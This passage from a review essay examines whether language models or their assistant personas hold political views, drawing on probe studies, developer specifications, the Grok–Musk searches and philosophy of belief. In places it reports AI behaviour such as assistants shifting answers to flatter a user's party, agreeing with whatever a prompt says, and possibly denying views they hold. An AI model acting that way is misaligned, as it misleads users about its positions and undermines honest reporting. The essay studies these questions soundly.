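A probe can succeed even if the model does not use this information when it writes. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can apply activation steering. They add a multiple of $w$ to the activations as the model writes, as with persona vectors, and check whether the text shifts in the expected direction.

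Bućan and colleagues summarise three papers from 2025 that examined how models represent politics internally. Kim, Evans and Schein showed that models encode political ideology linearly and that it can be turned up or down. Cintas and colleagues found that liberal and conservative personas occupy more distinct regions of activation space than personas based on competing ethical frameworks, with the differences concentrated in the final third of the layers. Kabir introduced the term "ideological depth" for the richness of a model's political features. Kabir found that this depth varies greatly between models, and that refusals often result from gaps in capability rather than from safety rules.

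Kabir's finding suggests another explanation for leakage. A model with few features for conservative thought would play conservatives badly and might fall back on its default answers. An auditor could mistake this for a lean that the model carries into every role. The dial shows the range of positions a model can express. To learn whether the model has a position of its own, we need to know the dial's default setting and whether the dial returns to it during a role.

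### One truth probe, two partisans

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) examined how a persona changes the relations between concepts inside a model. Each system prompt was a single sentence, such as an instruction to respond as an American conservative Republican. Under each prompt, they recorded Llama 3.1 8B's activations for about 9,500 common words. They built axes such as good–bad by taking the difference between the two words in each of ten opposed pairs and averaging the results.

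With no system prompt, a word's position between liberal and conservative was unrelated to its position between good and bad (a correlation of 0.02), so the model showed no partisan preference on this measure. Under the liberal persona, words closer to "liberal" were also closer to "good" (0.75), while under the conservative persona, words closer to "conservative" were closer to "good" (0.79).

Statements on particular issues gave a different result. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes to detect truth and moral acceptability, using only uncontroversial examples and no persona. One pair of statements, for example, differed only in whether they called *2001: A Space Odyssey* a science fiction film or a romantic comedy. The researchers then applied the same probes to controversial statements.

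Without a system prompt, the probes rated most claims associated with liberals as true and nearly all liberal moral stances as acceptable. One probe gave the liberal factual claims a median 86% chance of being true, which rose to 98% under the liberal persona. Under the conservative persona, the median for these claims fell below 50% for all three kinds of probe. The median for conservative moral stances was between 3% and 21% under the liberal persona and between 67% and 97% under the conservative one.

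Under the conservative persona, the probes still classified many conservative factual claims as untrue, and the model rarely denied climate change. This could be a left-wing lean that survives the role, but it could also be factual knowledge, since some of the claims, such as massive fraud in the 2020 election, are false. Many real conservatives also accept that the climate is changing, so a character who does so may still be a good imitation. The moral stances depend less on facts and were much easier to reverse, which suggests that most of what persisted was knowledge.

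Kozlowski and colleagues also compared the personas with real partisan writing. They trained simpler word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, then measured how the relations between concepts differed between the two sides. The liberal and conservative personas differed in much the same way as the real texts, with an average correlation of 0.64 across eight language models.

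This comparison can't detect a lean that both personas share, however. If $L$ and $C$ are the relations that faithful imitations would have, and the model adds the same distortion $\delta$ to both, then

$$(L+\delta)-(C+\delta)=L-C.$$

The correlation would be the same whether $\delta$ was zero or large, so to find a shared lean, researchers would have to compare each persona with its own side's texts separately.

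### Does each persona have its own preferences?

A shared lean might also appear in how a model represents its preferences. Gilg and colleagues fitted a probe to the default assistant's task choices on Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, and it also worked, imperfectly, for other personas. The probe might detect what the assistant in particular likes, or a representation that several personas use for whatever each of them likes.

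These possibilities can be distinguished because the evil persona's preferences correlate slightly negatively with the assistant's (−0.15). On Gemma, the probe's estimates correlated with the assistant's preferences at 0.87. If the probe had learned only the assistant's tastes, and its errors were unrelated to the evil persona's preferences, its estimates should have correlated with those preferences at about 0.87 × (−0.15) = −0.13. The actual correlation was +0.24. Across seven personas, including the assistant, a probe trained on any one of them predicted each of the others better than the similarity between their preferences would suggest.

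A probe might do this by detecting the topic or wording of a task. To check, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate program that encodes a text's content. They then gave both probes conversations in which the model carried out a harmful task or a harmless one on the same subject. With the default assistant, the harmless tasks scored higher on both probes. When Gemma took on the evil persona, the main probe's harmful score minus its harmless score went from −4.52 to +1.15, while the content probe's difference stayed negative. On Qwen, the main probe's difference shrank but did not reverse.

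Smaller changes to the character also shifted the probe's score. Gilg and colleagues wrote ten-sentence biographies and changed one sentence to make the character fascinated or bored by a particular subject. They ranked 50 tasks by how much the probe's score changed. The task on that subject came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen.

Two results suggest that the direction represents preference rather than obedience to the persona instruction. When the researchers applied the steering to the words of a harmless task, the evil persona chose that task, whereas steering along a direction for obedience should always have favoured the harmful one. The probe also transferred to characters that other researchers had trained into Llama 3.1 8B, where no persona instruction was present.

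So on Gemma at least, the direction seems to represent roughly "preferred by whoever is speaking". Personas share this scale but rank things differently on it. They share it only partly, since each probe was biased towards the persona it was trained on. This bias more likely comes from the training data than from the assistant's preferences lingering in other roles, because the other personas' probes had the same kind of bias.

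Another check supports treating the default assistant as a persona. When the researchers told Gemma that it was a helpful assistant, its preferences over 200 tasks correlated at 0.975 with those it showed when the prompt named no persona. We would expect this if Gemma adopts the assistant persona by default.

### Representing an ideology and holding one

A model can't predict political writing well without representing the ideologies behind it, but this doesn't show that it holds them, just as a historian can understand fascist beliefs in detail without being a fascist. A liberal–conservative direction in a network shows that the model distinguishes the two, and successfully steering the model along it shows that the distinction affects its text, but a model with no preference between them would produce both results.

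Evidence that a model holds an ideology would have to show that it favours one side whatever role it is playing. Suppose a probe measures how favourably the network represents political statement $i$ while it plays persona $k$, and write the reading as

$$r_k(i)=a_k(i)+g(i),$$

where $a_k(i)$ is the character's own evaluation and $g(i)$ is the same for every character. The model reading requires $g$ to be politically patterned, for example higher for left-wing statements than for right-wing ones. On the assistant reading, $g$ is close to zero and the lean is in $a_k$ for the default assistant.

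Researchers could estimate $g$ by averaging the readings over many personas, chosen so that left-wing and right-wing evaluations cancel out. They would need statements that depend on values, because a model that has learned that the climate is warming should represent that as true in every role. They would also need to check that $g$ affects behaviour. If it does, removing it from the activations should move the answers of socialist and conservative personas in the same direction. It should perhaps also change choices that questionnaires don't cover, such as which issues the model searches for before recommending a candidate.

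Nobody seems to have run this full test on politics. In the closest study, Gilg and colleagues found no clear preference common to all the personas, which counts against a large $g$, though their tasks were mostly things like mathematics, coding and fiction. The reversals that Kozlowski and colleagues found on moral questions also fit the assistant reading better. But if an evaluation that guides a character's choices is enough for that character to hold a view, the evil persona holds its views in the same sense as the assistant. The difference is that post-training makes the assistant the default character.

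## What is the default assistant trained to say about its own politics?

Several developers publish documents describing the character they want their default assistant to have, including how it should handle questions about its own political opinions. Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to mostly avoid sharing such opinions, OpenAI asks its models to take an objective point of view, and xAI has told Grok to give its own reasoned perspective. These instructions don't guarantee that the assistant has no political lean. A model can decline to state an opinion in conversation and still take the same side every time a questionnaire makes it choose.

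### What the developers ask for

Anthropic trains Claude using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants from it. On political topics, Claude should be even-handed by default, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and make the best case for most viewpoints on request. It should also generally avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who deal with the public do. Operators, the businesses that build services on Claude, can change these defaults, for example to provide one-sided arguments for debate practice.

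Anthropic writes as though Claude has opinions, and says Claude can decline to reveal them without being dishonest. One reason to do so is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its views could have an outsized effect on society. But Anthropic forbids vague answers meant to avoid controversy, which it calls "epistemic cowardice". If Claude favoured a wealth tax, it could openly decline to give its view, but it couldn't pretend to be undecided.

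OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who can override them and how. According to the commentator thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version lets users override the default "Assume an objective point of view" and another about presenting perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. In the April version, OpenAI (2025) explained that users have to override such defaults explicitly, whereas context or what the model knows about the user can override weaker guidelines.

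By that standard, a user who mentions being a Republican has not asked the model to stop being objective. Törnberg and Schimmel found that GPT-5's answers moved far to the right for such users. That seems to break the rule, unless the model took the user's remark as a request for a Republican's answer.

xAI publishes system prompts for Grok. In July 2025 it added an instruction to answer from independent analysis rather than from the stated beliefs of Elon Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. If someone asked about Grok's preferences, it was to offer a reasoned perspective of its own.

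Models don't always follow these documents. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' written specifications. Anthropic's models followed theirs most closely, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaging 84%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%, but scored lower on some important statements, including one about avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better than Anthropic's at presenting varied political opinions. The audit predates the 2026 constitution, so it doesn't show how well current models follow the current rules.

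### Denying a view and declining to share one

An assistant asked whether the state should tax large fortunes more heavily could reply that it has no political views, that it has a view but would rather not share it, or that it thinks the state should. The first two replies both leave the question unanswered, but they differ on whether the assistant has a view.

The assistant's denial that it has political views could be true. If so, its answers to a forced-choice test should be close to arbitrary. They should change when the researcher rewords the questions and favour neither side on average over many items. The model could also have learned to produce the denial when politics comes up, whether or not it is accurate. Or the denial could hide a steady tendency to favour one side, which a forced-choice test would reveal.

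A steady lean on a forced-choice test is evidence against the possibility that the assistant has no political views, if such a tendency counts as a view, which depends on one's theory of belief. The lean doesn't show whether the assistant's denial is a trained phrase or concealment, because an assistant could lean in either case. Concealment requires some connection between the lean and the denial, such as the network representing the denial as false while producing it. Researchers could look for this with truth probes like those Kozlowski and colleagues applied to partisan statements, though a probe trained on simple facts may not work on a model's statements about itself.

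### What a trained denial might teach

Whether the assistant denies having political views or declines to share them may also affect its honesty on other subjects. Marks and colleagues discuss a developer who wants a chatbot to keep its system prompt secret. The chatbot could do this by pretending not to know what the prompt contains or by saying that it can't reveal it. But if training strengthens whichever character would plausibly give the rewarded reply, rewarding pretended ignorance should make the assistant more willing to lie. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may likewise keep a system prompt confidential but may not claim that there isn't one.

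Marks and colleagues predict that if a developer trains an assistant to deny that it deserves moral consideration, the model might infer that the assistant believes the opposite and is lying, perhaps because someone has forced it to. Training an assistant to deny having political views could have the same effect.

The effect of training an assistant to say "I have no political views" depends on how much weight the model gave to each possible character beforehand. Suppose, as in the strict version of the theory, that training only changes the weights on existing characters, and that there are three candidates for the assistant. One has no political views, one has views and openly declines to share them, and one has views and denies it. The developer rewards the reply "I have no political views", which the first and third characters always give and the second never does. The table shows the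 result for two hypothetical sets of starting weights.

| Character | Human-like assistant: before → after | Machine-like assistant: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Has no views | 10% → 25% | 60% → 75% |
| Has views and openly declines | 60% → 0% | 20% → 0% |
| Has views and denies it | 30% → 75% | 20% → 25% |

Training the assistant to say it has no political views rules out a character that has views but openly declines to share them. It doesn't change the relative odds of the other two characters, one that has views and lies about them and one that has none. If the model represents the assistant as much like a person, the liar is the most likely character, because few people who can discuss politics fluently have no political views. If the model represents the assistant as a machine that could lack opinions, the denial is probably true of the character, and the training teaches it little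 dishonesty.

The argument is therefore weaker for politics than for the system prompt. A chatbot with a system prompt can read it, so a claim not to know its contents is certainly false. Whether a chatbot has political views is open to dispute, and the training data include many chatbots that say they have none. But if the same post-training also rewards left-leaning answers, it makes a character with no views less likely and one that leans left and denies it more likely.

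A developer could test this by training one copy of a model to deny having political views and another to decline to share them, then comparing how often the two lie about unrelated matters. Marks and colleagues also list a reply to questions about emotions that avoids denial, in which the assistant says that it is unclear whether AI systems have emotions and that its developer trained it to say so. A similar answer about politics would be honest even if the assistant turned out to have a political lean.

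### What neutral answers hide

On a questionnaire, the neutral option is often the closest thing to declining to answer. In tests by Bućan and colleagues, Qwen without a persona chose it for most items, while Gemini rarely did. The researchers recorded refusals separately from neutral answers.

Outright refusals were very rare. When Bućan and colleagues ran the baseline five more times for a follow-up, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused three of 350 questions, and the other six models refused none. Claude's answers don't necessarily conflict with Anthropic's instruction not to volunteer opinions, because the test asked for them.

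It is also unclear whether Claude's answers to such a test are statements of opinion. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speaker and listener know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. Answers given in the role of a revolutionary are clearly performative, but baseline answers are harder to classify. Anthropic notes that Claude can explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, and a model might similarly pick an answer code because the task requires one.

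Neutral answers pull a score towards the centre, as random ones do. If two models both averaged −0.5 on the questions where they took a side, one with Gemini's neutral rate (6.4%) would score −0.47 overall, and one with Qwen's (81.6%) would score −0.09. But across the seven models, Bućan and colleagues found little relation between how often a model stayed neutral and where it fell on the compass. This suggests that models which stayed neutral more often were more one-sided when they took a side.

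Neutral answers nearly vanished under the most extreme personas, falling below 1% for the authoritarian and libertarian ones. The model has to take sides to imitate such personas convincingly, since a revolutionary, for example, would have an opinion about private property. The drop therefore doesn't show that the personas revealed positions hidden behind the neutral answers.

To find out whether the assistant leans politically behind its neutral answers, a researcher would have to remove the neutral option while keeping the assistant persona. The American survey tests by Aldahoul and colleagues offer some evidence, because two models that often declined to answer "as an LLM" mostly took their usual sides when they did answer.

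The companies' own tests of even-handedness mostly don't measure whether the assistant has political views. According to the news article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, OpenAI's October 2025 test is meant to stop the model from expressing political opinions of its own. An assistant with no lean and an assistant that hides one would both do well on that part of the test. Anthropic's test compares responses to paired prompts, as Bućan and colleagues note, so it can detect unequal treatment whether or not the assistant states an opinion. Both tests allow for an assistant that has political views, as long as they don't show in its answers.

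Comparing how a model treats opposing political views is probably more relevant to ordinary use than asking for its own. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week for *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026). About 5.75% of American conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked whom or what to vote for. That is roughly one voting question for every 575 conversations on those topics. If Claude has a political lean, it would mostly reach users through the facts and arguments Claude selects, not through declared opinions.

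### Grok looks up its owner's opinions

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering contested questions. The programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the conflict and then answered "Israel". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok didn't search for Musk's posts. Willison found nothing in the system prompt that told Grok to consult Musk's views.

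xAI gave an explanation a few days later. When a user asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion. But it also knew that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to align itself with them. xAI then added the instruction about independent analysis to the system prompt.

Grok started with a denial and ended with an opinion. If xAI's explanation is right, Grok inferred what its politics should be from facts about who made it. That fits the view of the assistant as a character whose missing traits the model fills in. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing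 so. A model could plausibly learn an assistant's politics in the same way.

The searches show that Grok consulted Musk's posts, but not how much the posts affected its answers, since it might have answered "Israel" anyway. xAI's account of Grok's reasoning is less certain than the searches, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer. Telling Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs may not completely remove their influence, because a model trained on thousands of articles about Musk can draw on his opinions without searching for them.

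### Whose lean is it?

If a developer deliberately gave the assistant conservative opinions, the lean would clearly be the developer's doing. The usual left-of-centre scores are harder to attribute to the developer, because Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution. A company can be responsible for a lean it didn't want, particularly if it knows about the lean and releases the model anyway, but such a lean is poor evidence of the company's own politics.

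If training a model to act like a professional can also give it a professional's politics, a developer might introduce a political lean without noticing. The blogger Szczesny argues that Claude's constitution contains strong cultural frames, including "norms of professional reticence" about hot-button issues, and that not all of these frames are useful outside the United States.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, addresses another way a company could impose its values. OpenAI doesn't want its models to use the company's view of what is good for society to decide which instructions to obey, because the company would then be judging moral questions at a very broad level. So it has them follow a chain of command that includes the Model Spec and instructions from developers and users. This gives users more freedom, but OpenAI still has to decide what counts as an objective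 answer when a user gives no instructions.

Attributing a political lean to the developer, the character or the model can answer different questions. The developer may be responsible for the lean, and the default assistant may be the only character that expresses it. The model's weights produce it whether or not other characters share it.

A political lean may be the assistant character's own even if a company trained it in. Some people would deny this, but their objection assumes that the character had other opinions before the training. Marks and colleagues suggest that Claude's constitution partly constitutes Claude, so there may have been no earlier Claude for Anthropic to overrule. The base model could simulate many characters with political opinions, but none of them was yet the assistant.

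Responsibility becomes harder to assign when a service personalises the assistant. As Bućan and colleagues point out, someone who writes a persona by hand can be held to account for it. But if software builds a profile from a user's past conversations and adjusts it automatically, the assistant may end up with political positions that nobody chose and the user can't inspect.

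## When can a political view be sincerely attributed to a model or its character?

A speaker is sincere when they say what they believe. This requires that the speaker can hold beliefs, has one on the topic, and says something that matches it. A parrot that repeats a party slogan doesn't hold beliefs in the relevant sense. Someone who picks an answer about a treaty they have never heard of has beliefs, but none about the treaty. A press secretary who defends a policy they privately oppose has a belief about it but says something else. A chatbot's political answers could fail any of these conditions, so even a very stable lean doesn't settle whether they are sincere. Asking the assistant whether it means what it says doesn't help much, because developers train its answers to that question too.

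### Can a language model believe anything?

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warns that words like "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see language models as more human than they are. He also argues that a bare model doesn't really know anything, because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training rewards with how the model earns the reward. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, and tracking the truth helped them do it. A model might likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, add that post-training rewards more than prediction.

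This reply is weaker for politics than for facts. Information about the boiling point of water helps a model predict almost any text that mentions it, but the content of a text about a wealth tax depends mostly on its author's opinion, as in Andreas's encyclopedia.

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), a later set of clarifications, refers back to role play as a safer context for words like "believes". "The assistant believes in a wealth tax" would then be true only of the character being played, just as "Hamlet believes his uncle is a murderer" is true of Hamlet and not of the actor.

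Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, deny that a model's output means anything. They argue that words need a speaker's intentions to have a definite meaning, and that language models have no such intentions. "A bat is stuck in the window" could be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, depending on which the speaker meant. Political words can be ambiguous in the same way. "Liberal", for example, means different things in Washington and Paris. If nothing determines which meaning a chatbot intended, it hasn't expressed an opinion, whether sincere or insincere.

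Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), explain how a model's text could have meaning even if the model intends nothing. A photocopy of a biography still refers to Shakespeare because the copier passes on the meaning of the author's words. A model could similarly pass on the meaning of its training text, even in sentences that nobody has written before. But this would not make the model's political statements sincere, just as a photocopied manifesto keeps its meaning even though the photocopier doesn't believe it.

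They then raise a problem for this view. Models can invent a name for something new, such as part of a picture they have just drawn with text characters. The name can't get its reference from the training data, because nobody there used it for that thing. It would be easy to explain if the model intended the name to refer to it. According to interpretationism, a position in the philosophy of mind, nothing more is needed: a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. It needn't be conscious or intelligent, or have any particular internal structure. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that if interpretationism is true, there is evidence that language models have beliefs. Goldstein and Lederman (2025) apply the same theory to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?*

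An interpretationist would ask how much we can predict by supposing that the assistant favours a wealth tax. If that supposition predicts what the assistant will put in a draft budget and which objections it will raise to a speech, the belief explains something. If it predicts only the answers to more questionnaires, we could predict those equally well from how the model tends to answer questionnaires. Millière and Buckner describe a stronger argument by Cappelen and Dever, who start from the fact that people routinely and literally say that chatbots answer questions. They argue that answering a question presupposes beliefs and intentions, so we are justified in attributing those as well. Sceptics dispute the starting point, since a chatbot might produce the text of an answer without answering in the sense that presupposes beliefs and intentions.

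Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), look for internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act. They argue that language models have the representations, but they find the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive. Coding agents carry out long plans, which looks like acting on beliefs and desires, but users set the agents' goals, and each session starts afresh.

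They consider instability potentially the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs, because small changes in a prompt can change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each session may create a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model may have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and what it says can differ from what it believes.

Neither reply would justify treating a questionnaire score as a sincere political view. If every conversation has its own agent, an auditor who opens a new conversation for each of 62 statements has asked 62 agents one question each. The score then describes a population, as an opinion poll does. If the model is trying to please, it may have beliefs, but its political answers are not reliable reports of them.

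### Could the character be the believer?

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that the character is a better candidate than the model. They are responding to Jonathan Birch, who thinks that the companion people seem to meet in a chatbot is an illusion. Ten exchanges may run on ten copies of a model in ten data centres, and Birch thinks only the transcript lasts from one reply to the next. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation and continues for as long as the model in use can carry on the same psychology from the transcript. For example, an assistant scolded for being condescending may apologise more readily later, whichever data centre produces the reply.

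They call this a mind on interpretationist grounds. They compare chatbots with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the queen's next move from her desire to keep order at court, so she seems to have a mind of her own. But he can predict it just as well from Roberta's ideas about the queen and her wish to keep the game going. This explanation also covers moments when Roberta steps out of the role, so Callum doesn't need to suppose that the queen has a mind as well.

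Keeling and Street also compare chatbots with Wilson, the volleyball that a stranded man befriends in the film *Cast Away*. Two castaways could imagine different personalities for Wilson, and nothing about the ball would show either of them to be wrong. But two users who disagree about a chatbot's views can find out from its replies who is right.

The queen has no mind of her own because Roberta's mind explains what the queen does. Keeling and Street deny that a chatbot has a mind like Roberta's behind it. They cite Marks and colleagues, who found that an instruction-tuned model behaved much like a base model without the usual chat formatting. That is weak evidence for a claim so important to their argument, and the coin-flip test suggests that some of the assistant's preferences affect text outside the assistant's own part. If the model did have political aims of its own, the assistant would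 be like the queen, and any sincere political view would be the model's.

Keeling and Street present their case as plausible rather than proven. It depends on interpretationism, which they don't defend, and it doesn't show that any character is conscious. They also exclude characters whose behavior we can predict without supposing that they have minds. A model told only "You are a pirate" will produce pirate clichés, which we can predict from the instruction alone. A persona that consists of the word "conservative" would presumably be excluded for the same reason. They allow that a character can remain the same through gradual change, as a person does while growing up, but a jailbreak may replace it with a different character.

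### What would count as a political belief?

Herrmann and Levinstein don't think behaviour alone is enough to find stable beliefs in a language model. They look for an internal state that marks sentences as true or false, and regard it as belief-like to the degree that it meets four conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | Example: a belief about a wealth tax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right where the model should know the answer | There is no agreed answer to check against |
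| Coherence | The state respects logic and paraphrase | A model that accepts "the state should tax large fortunes more heavily" rejects the negation |
| Uniformity | One method of reading the state works across subjects | A method that works for geography also works for taxation |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces text | Changing the state changes the model's advice and essays as well as its survey answers |

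Accuracy is the hardest condition to apply to politics. Herrmann and Levinstein say that "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" is too contested to be part of an accuracy test. Value judgements are even harder to include, since people could agree on every economic fact and still disagree about whether a wealth tax is fair. Researchers can still check their method for accuracy on settled facts and then, if it is uniform enough, apply it to political statements.

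But a method can pass that check without detecting truth. True statements about settled facts are usually also accepted by scientists or believed by most Westerners, so a probe that detects one of these other properties will do as well as a probe for truth. On political statements, the probes can give different results. If the people who write most online text lean left, a probe for "widely accepted" would mark left-wing statements as true, and researchers could mistake the model's record of popular opinion for its own belief. The same concern applies to the truth probes that Kozlowski and colleagues used on partisan claims.

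Some probes have failed in a similar way. Azaria and Mitchell developed their method on data with no negated sentences. When Levinstein and Herrmann added some, its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Friedman and Duede (2026) report in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that later work found one general direction for truth and another that depends on whether the sentence is negated. That is more promising for uniformity, but it doesn't establish that the same direction works for politics.

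The coherence condition is easier to apply, as long as we don't confuse it with loyalty to a party line, since a socialist can coherently want strict border controls. A model fails this condition if it agrees 80% of the time that the state should tax large fortunes more heavily and 60% of the time that it should not. If "agree" and "disagree" are the only answers, a coherent respondent's two rates should add up to 100%. The model's add up to 140%, which suggests that it tends to agree with whatever the prompt contains.

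Even a coherent pair of rates would not measure the model's degree of belief. Millière and Buckner report Keeling and Street's argument that a model's confidence in a claim cannot be reliably inferred from the probability that it produces the words expressing that claim. A model that produces "agree" with probability 0.8 might be 80% confident in the policy, or it might be imitating a population in which 80% of people support it.

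A state could meet all four conditions without being a belief. Friedman and Duede distinguish belief from acceptance, which means treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. For the length of a trial, a defence lawyer may accept that a client is innocent without believing it. Acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief holds across situations and responds to evidence. Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, so researchers also need to observe behaviour in many settings.

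### The model, the assistant and the persona

If a model itself holds political beliefs, they should stay the same in every role it plays. The evidence is mostly against this. A one-sentence persona reversed many of the moral evaluations that Kozlowski and colleagues found inside Llama, though factual evaluations were harder to change. There is therefore a better case that the model believes the climate is warming than that it believes in a wealth tax. Nobody has yet found a political representation that stays fixed across roles and also drives what the model writes. One may still exist in some models, such as the version of Mistral that Taubenfeld and colleagues trained on a simulated Republican's answers.

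The case for attributing a political view is stronger for the default assistant. Large models without a persona instruction mostly stay on the same side when researchers reword a statement. They also favored left-wing users in debates that Elbouanani and colleagues ran, where the models responded to arguments instead of a questionnaire. This is some evidence that the position meets the use condition, though researchers have not traced it to an internal state.

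But the assistant's apparent views can depend heavily on its audience, as GPT-5's did when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. Since a user's party membership is not evidence about taxes or abortion, a position that changes with it looks more like acceptance than belief. Alternatively, the assistant may have a belief and hide it from the Republican, in which case it has a view but isn't sincere about it.

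When a detailed persona's beliefs match its reasons for saying what it says, we learn little, because the prompt supplies both. For example, a model given 200 words on why all wealth is theft will probably defend that position in any format, which can make the persona appear to be a firm believer.

Researchers would learn more by making a character's stated opinions differ from those the network represents it as holding. They could ask a model to play a committed conservative who hides this from left-wing colleagues, then have the colleagues leave the room. Suppose the network kept representing the conservative opinions as the character's own during the left-wing small talk, and the character acted on them afterwards. We could then sensibly call the character sincere or insincere, depending on whether its words matched those opinions. But a novelist can keep track of a secret held by a character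 who has no real beliefs, so the result would show that the model's character has a belief only if interpretationism or something like it is true.

### Does a position survive an argument?

In *Testing Conviction*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) tried to separate real political positions from superficial ones by arguing with the models. They tested 12 models, most of them small, on 19 statements from the Political Compass Test that they identified as economic. Eight leaned left and four leaned right. Because right-leaning models are hard to find, they had made three of those four by further training on right-wing material.

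Kabir and colleagues had each model respond to a statement in its own words, and a separate program classified the response as agreement or disagreement. They then gave the model the statement again with an argument for or against it, written by DeepSeek-R1-32B. They called the model's position "true" if it stayed on the same side and "performative" if it switched. They repeated the test with instructions to respond as a left-leaning person and as a right-leaning person.

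Without a persona, only about half of the positions survived. The published percentages correspond to the following counts.

| Models | Left-wing answers that survived | Right-wing answers that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Eight left-leaning | 57 of 110 (52%) | 16 of 42 (38%) |
| Four right-leaning | 10 of 26 (38%) | 34 of 50 (68%) |

Both groups were better at defending answers that fitted their general lean than answers that didn't. This suggests that the lean reflects more than their first answers, although many of the answers it was based on were easy to overturn.

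Individual left-leaning models behaved consistently on 58% to 95% of the 19 topics, and right-leaning models on 63% to 89%. The abstract overstates this consistency by presenting the highest scores, 95% and 89%, as the shares of left-leaning and right-leaning models that behaved consistently.

The definition of consistency is also lenient. A topic counts as consistent if at least one position survived under the three instructions (none, left, right) and no surviving positions were on opposite sides. Suppose a model has no views, picks a side by tossing a coin under each instruction, and keeps its position with probability $s$ when it meets an argument. Its expected score is

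$$P(\text{consistent})=2\left[\left(1-\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^3-(1-s)^3\right].$$

A model that picked its positions by coin toss would be consistent on an average of 59% of topics if half of those positions survived, which is about the same as the lowest scores in the study. Mistral 7B was consistent on 11 topics, contradicted itself on one, and had no surviving position on seven. If 28% of its positions survived, the coin-tossing model would average about ten consistent topics, two with contradictions, and seven with no surviving position.

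Llama 2 13B had the best result, with a surviving position on every topic and a contradiction on only one. A model that picked positions at random and kept 80% of them would contradict itself on about 11. But the test would also count a model as inconsistent if it played both roles well, arguing firmly for the left in one and for the right in the other. The test therefore favours models that are bad at playing characters, and it would be a poor way to assess the large models that now follow persona instructions closely.

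Kabir and colleagues also sampled ten answers to each statement, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured how evenly the answers were spread over the groups. Positions that later changed under argument tended to have a greater spread. In the best case, a randomly chosen "performative" position had a greater spread than a randomly chosen "true" one 78% of the time, where chance would be 50%. They interpret this as evidence that performative positions come from uncertainty about the topic. We would also expect this result if some answers are simply unstable and tend to change both when the model is given an argument and when it is sampled again.

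The researchers looked for hidden beliefs by having models argue against their own political lean and trying to detect pretence. They used GPT-4o as a judge, a measure of how predictable the text was, and a lie detector applied to the models' activations. None of these methods worked well, and the researchers conclude that models have no internal ideological beliefs. That conclusion is too strong, because poor detectors would give the same result and the experiment assumed from the start that a left-leaning model was being genuine whenever it played a left-winger.

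Treating resistance to argument as a sign of sincerity has a deeper problem. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's claim that people have a belief only if they can change it in response to strong evidence against it. Someone who drops a position after hearing a good objection could have been sincere both before and after. The conviction test would label that person "performative", but it would label a slogan that a model had learned by rote "true" because the slogan would survive every objection.

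A better test would vary the quality of the argument. A model that holds a view for reasons should change its position much more often after a good argument than after a bad one of the same length and apparent confidence. A model that only repeats a slogan would almost never change its position after either, and one that gives in to anyone would often change it after both. People disagree about which political arguments are good, so the bad ones should have clear flaws, such as an invented statistic or a contradiction. In some trials, the user should also say they disagree with the argument they present, so that researchers can distinguish persuasion from sycophancy.

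A firm tone isn't a reliable sign of conviction. Khetan and Khetan had judges rate how strongly models committed to a stance, from 0 to 5. The average was 3.08 when the models were asked about an issue directly and 4.47 during role-play scenarios, with a peak of 4.75 when the scenario included a deadline and a question about what was non-negotiable. The models became firmer because the prompts called for firmness. Their left-right scores hardly moved as the scenarios went on, shifting by an average of 0.61 points on a 200-point scale.

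### Studying ideology without belief

Researchers can also set aside the question of belief. Aldahoul and colleagues define ideology by behaviour, call their estimates "role-conditioned ideological patterns", and compare them to vote-based measures of legislators' ideology. A legislator may vote for a bill because the party leadership insists, but the voting record still helps predict the next vote.

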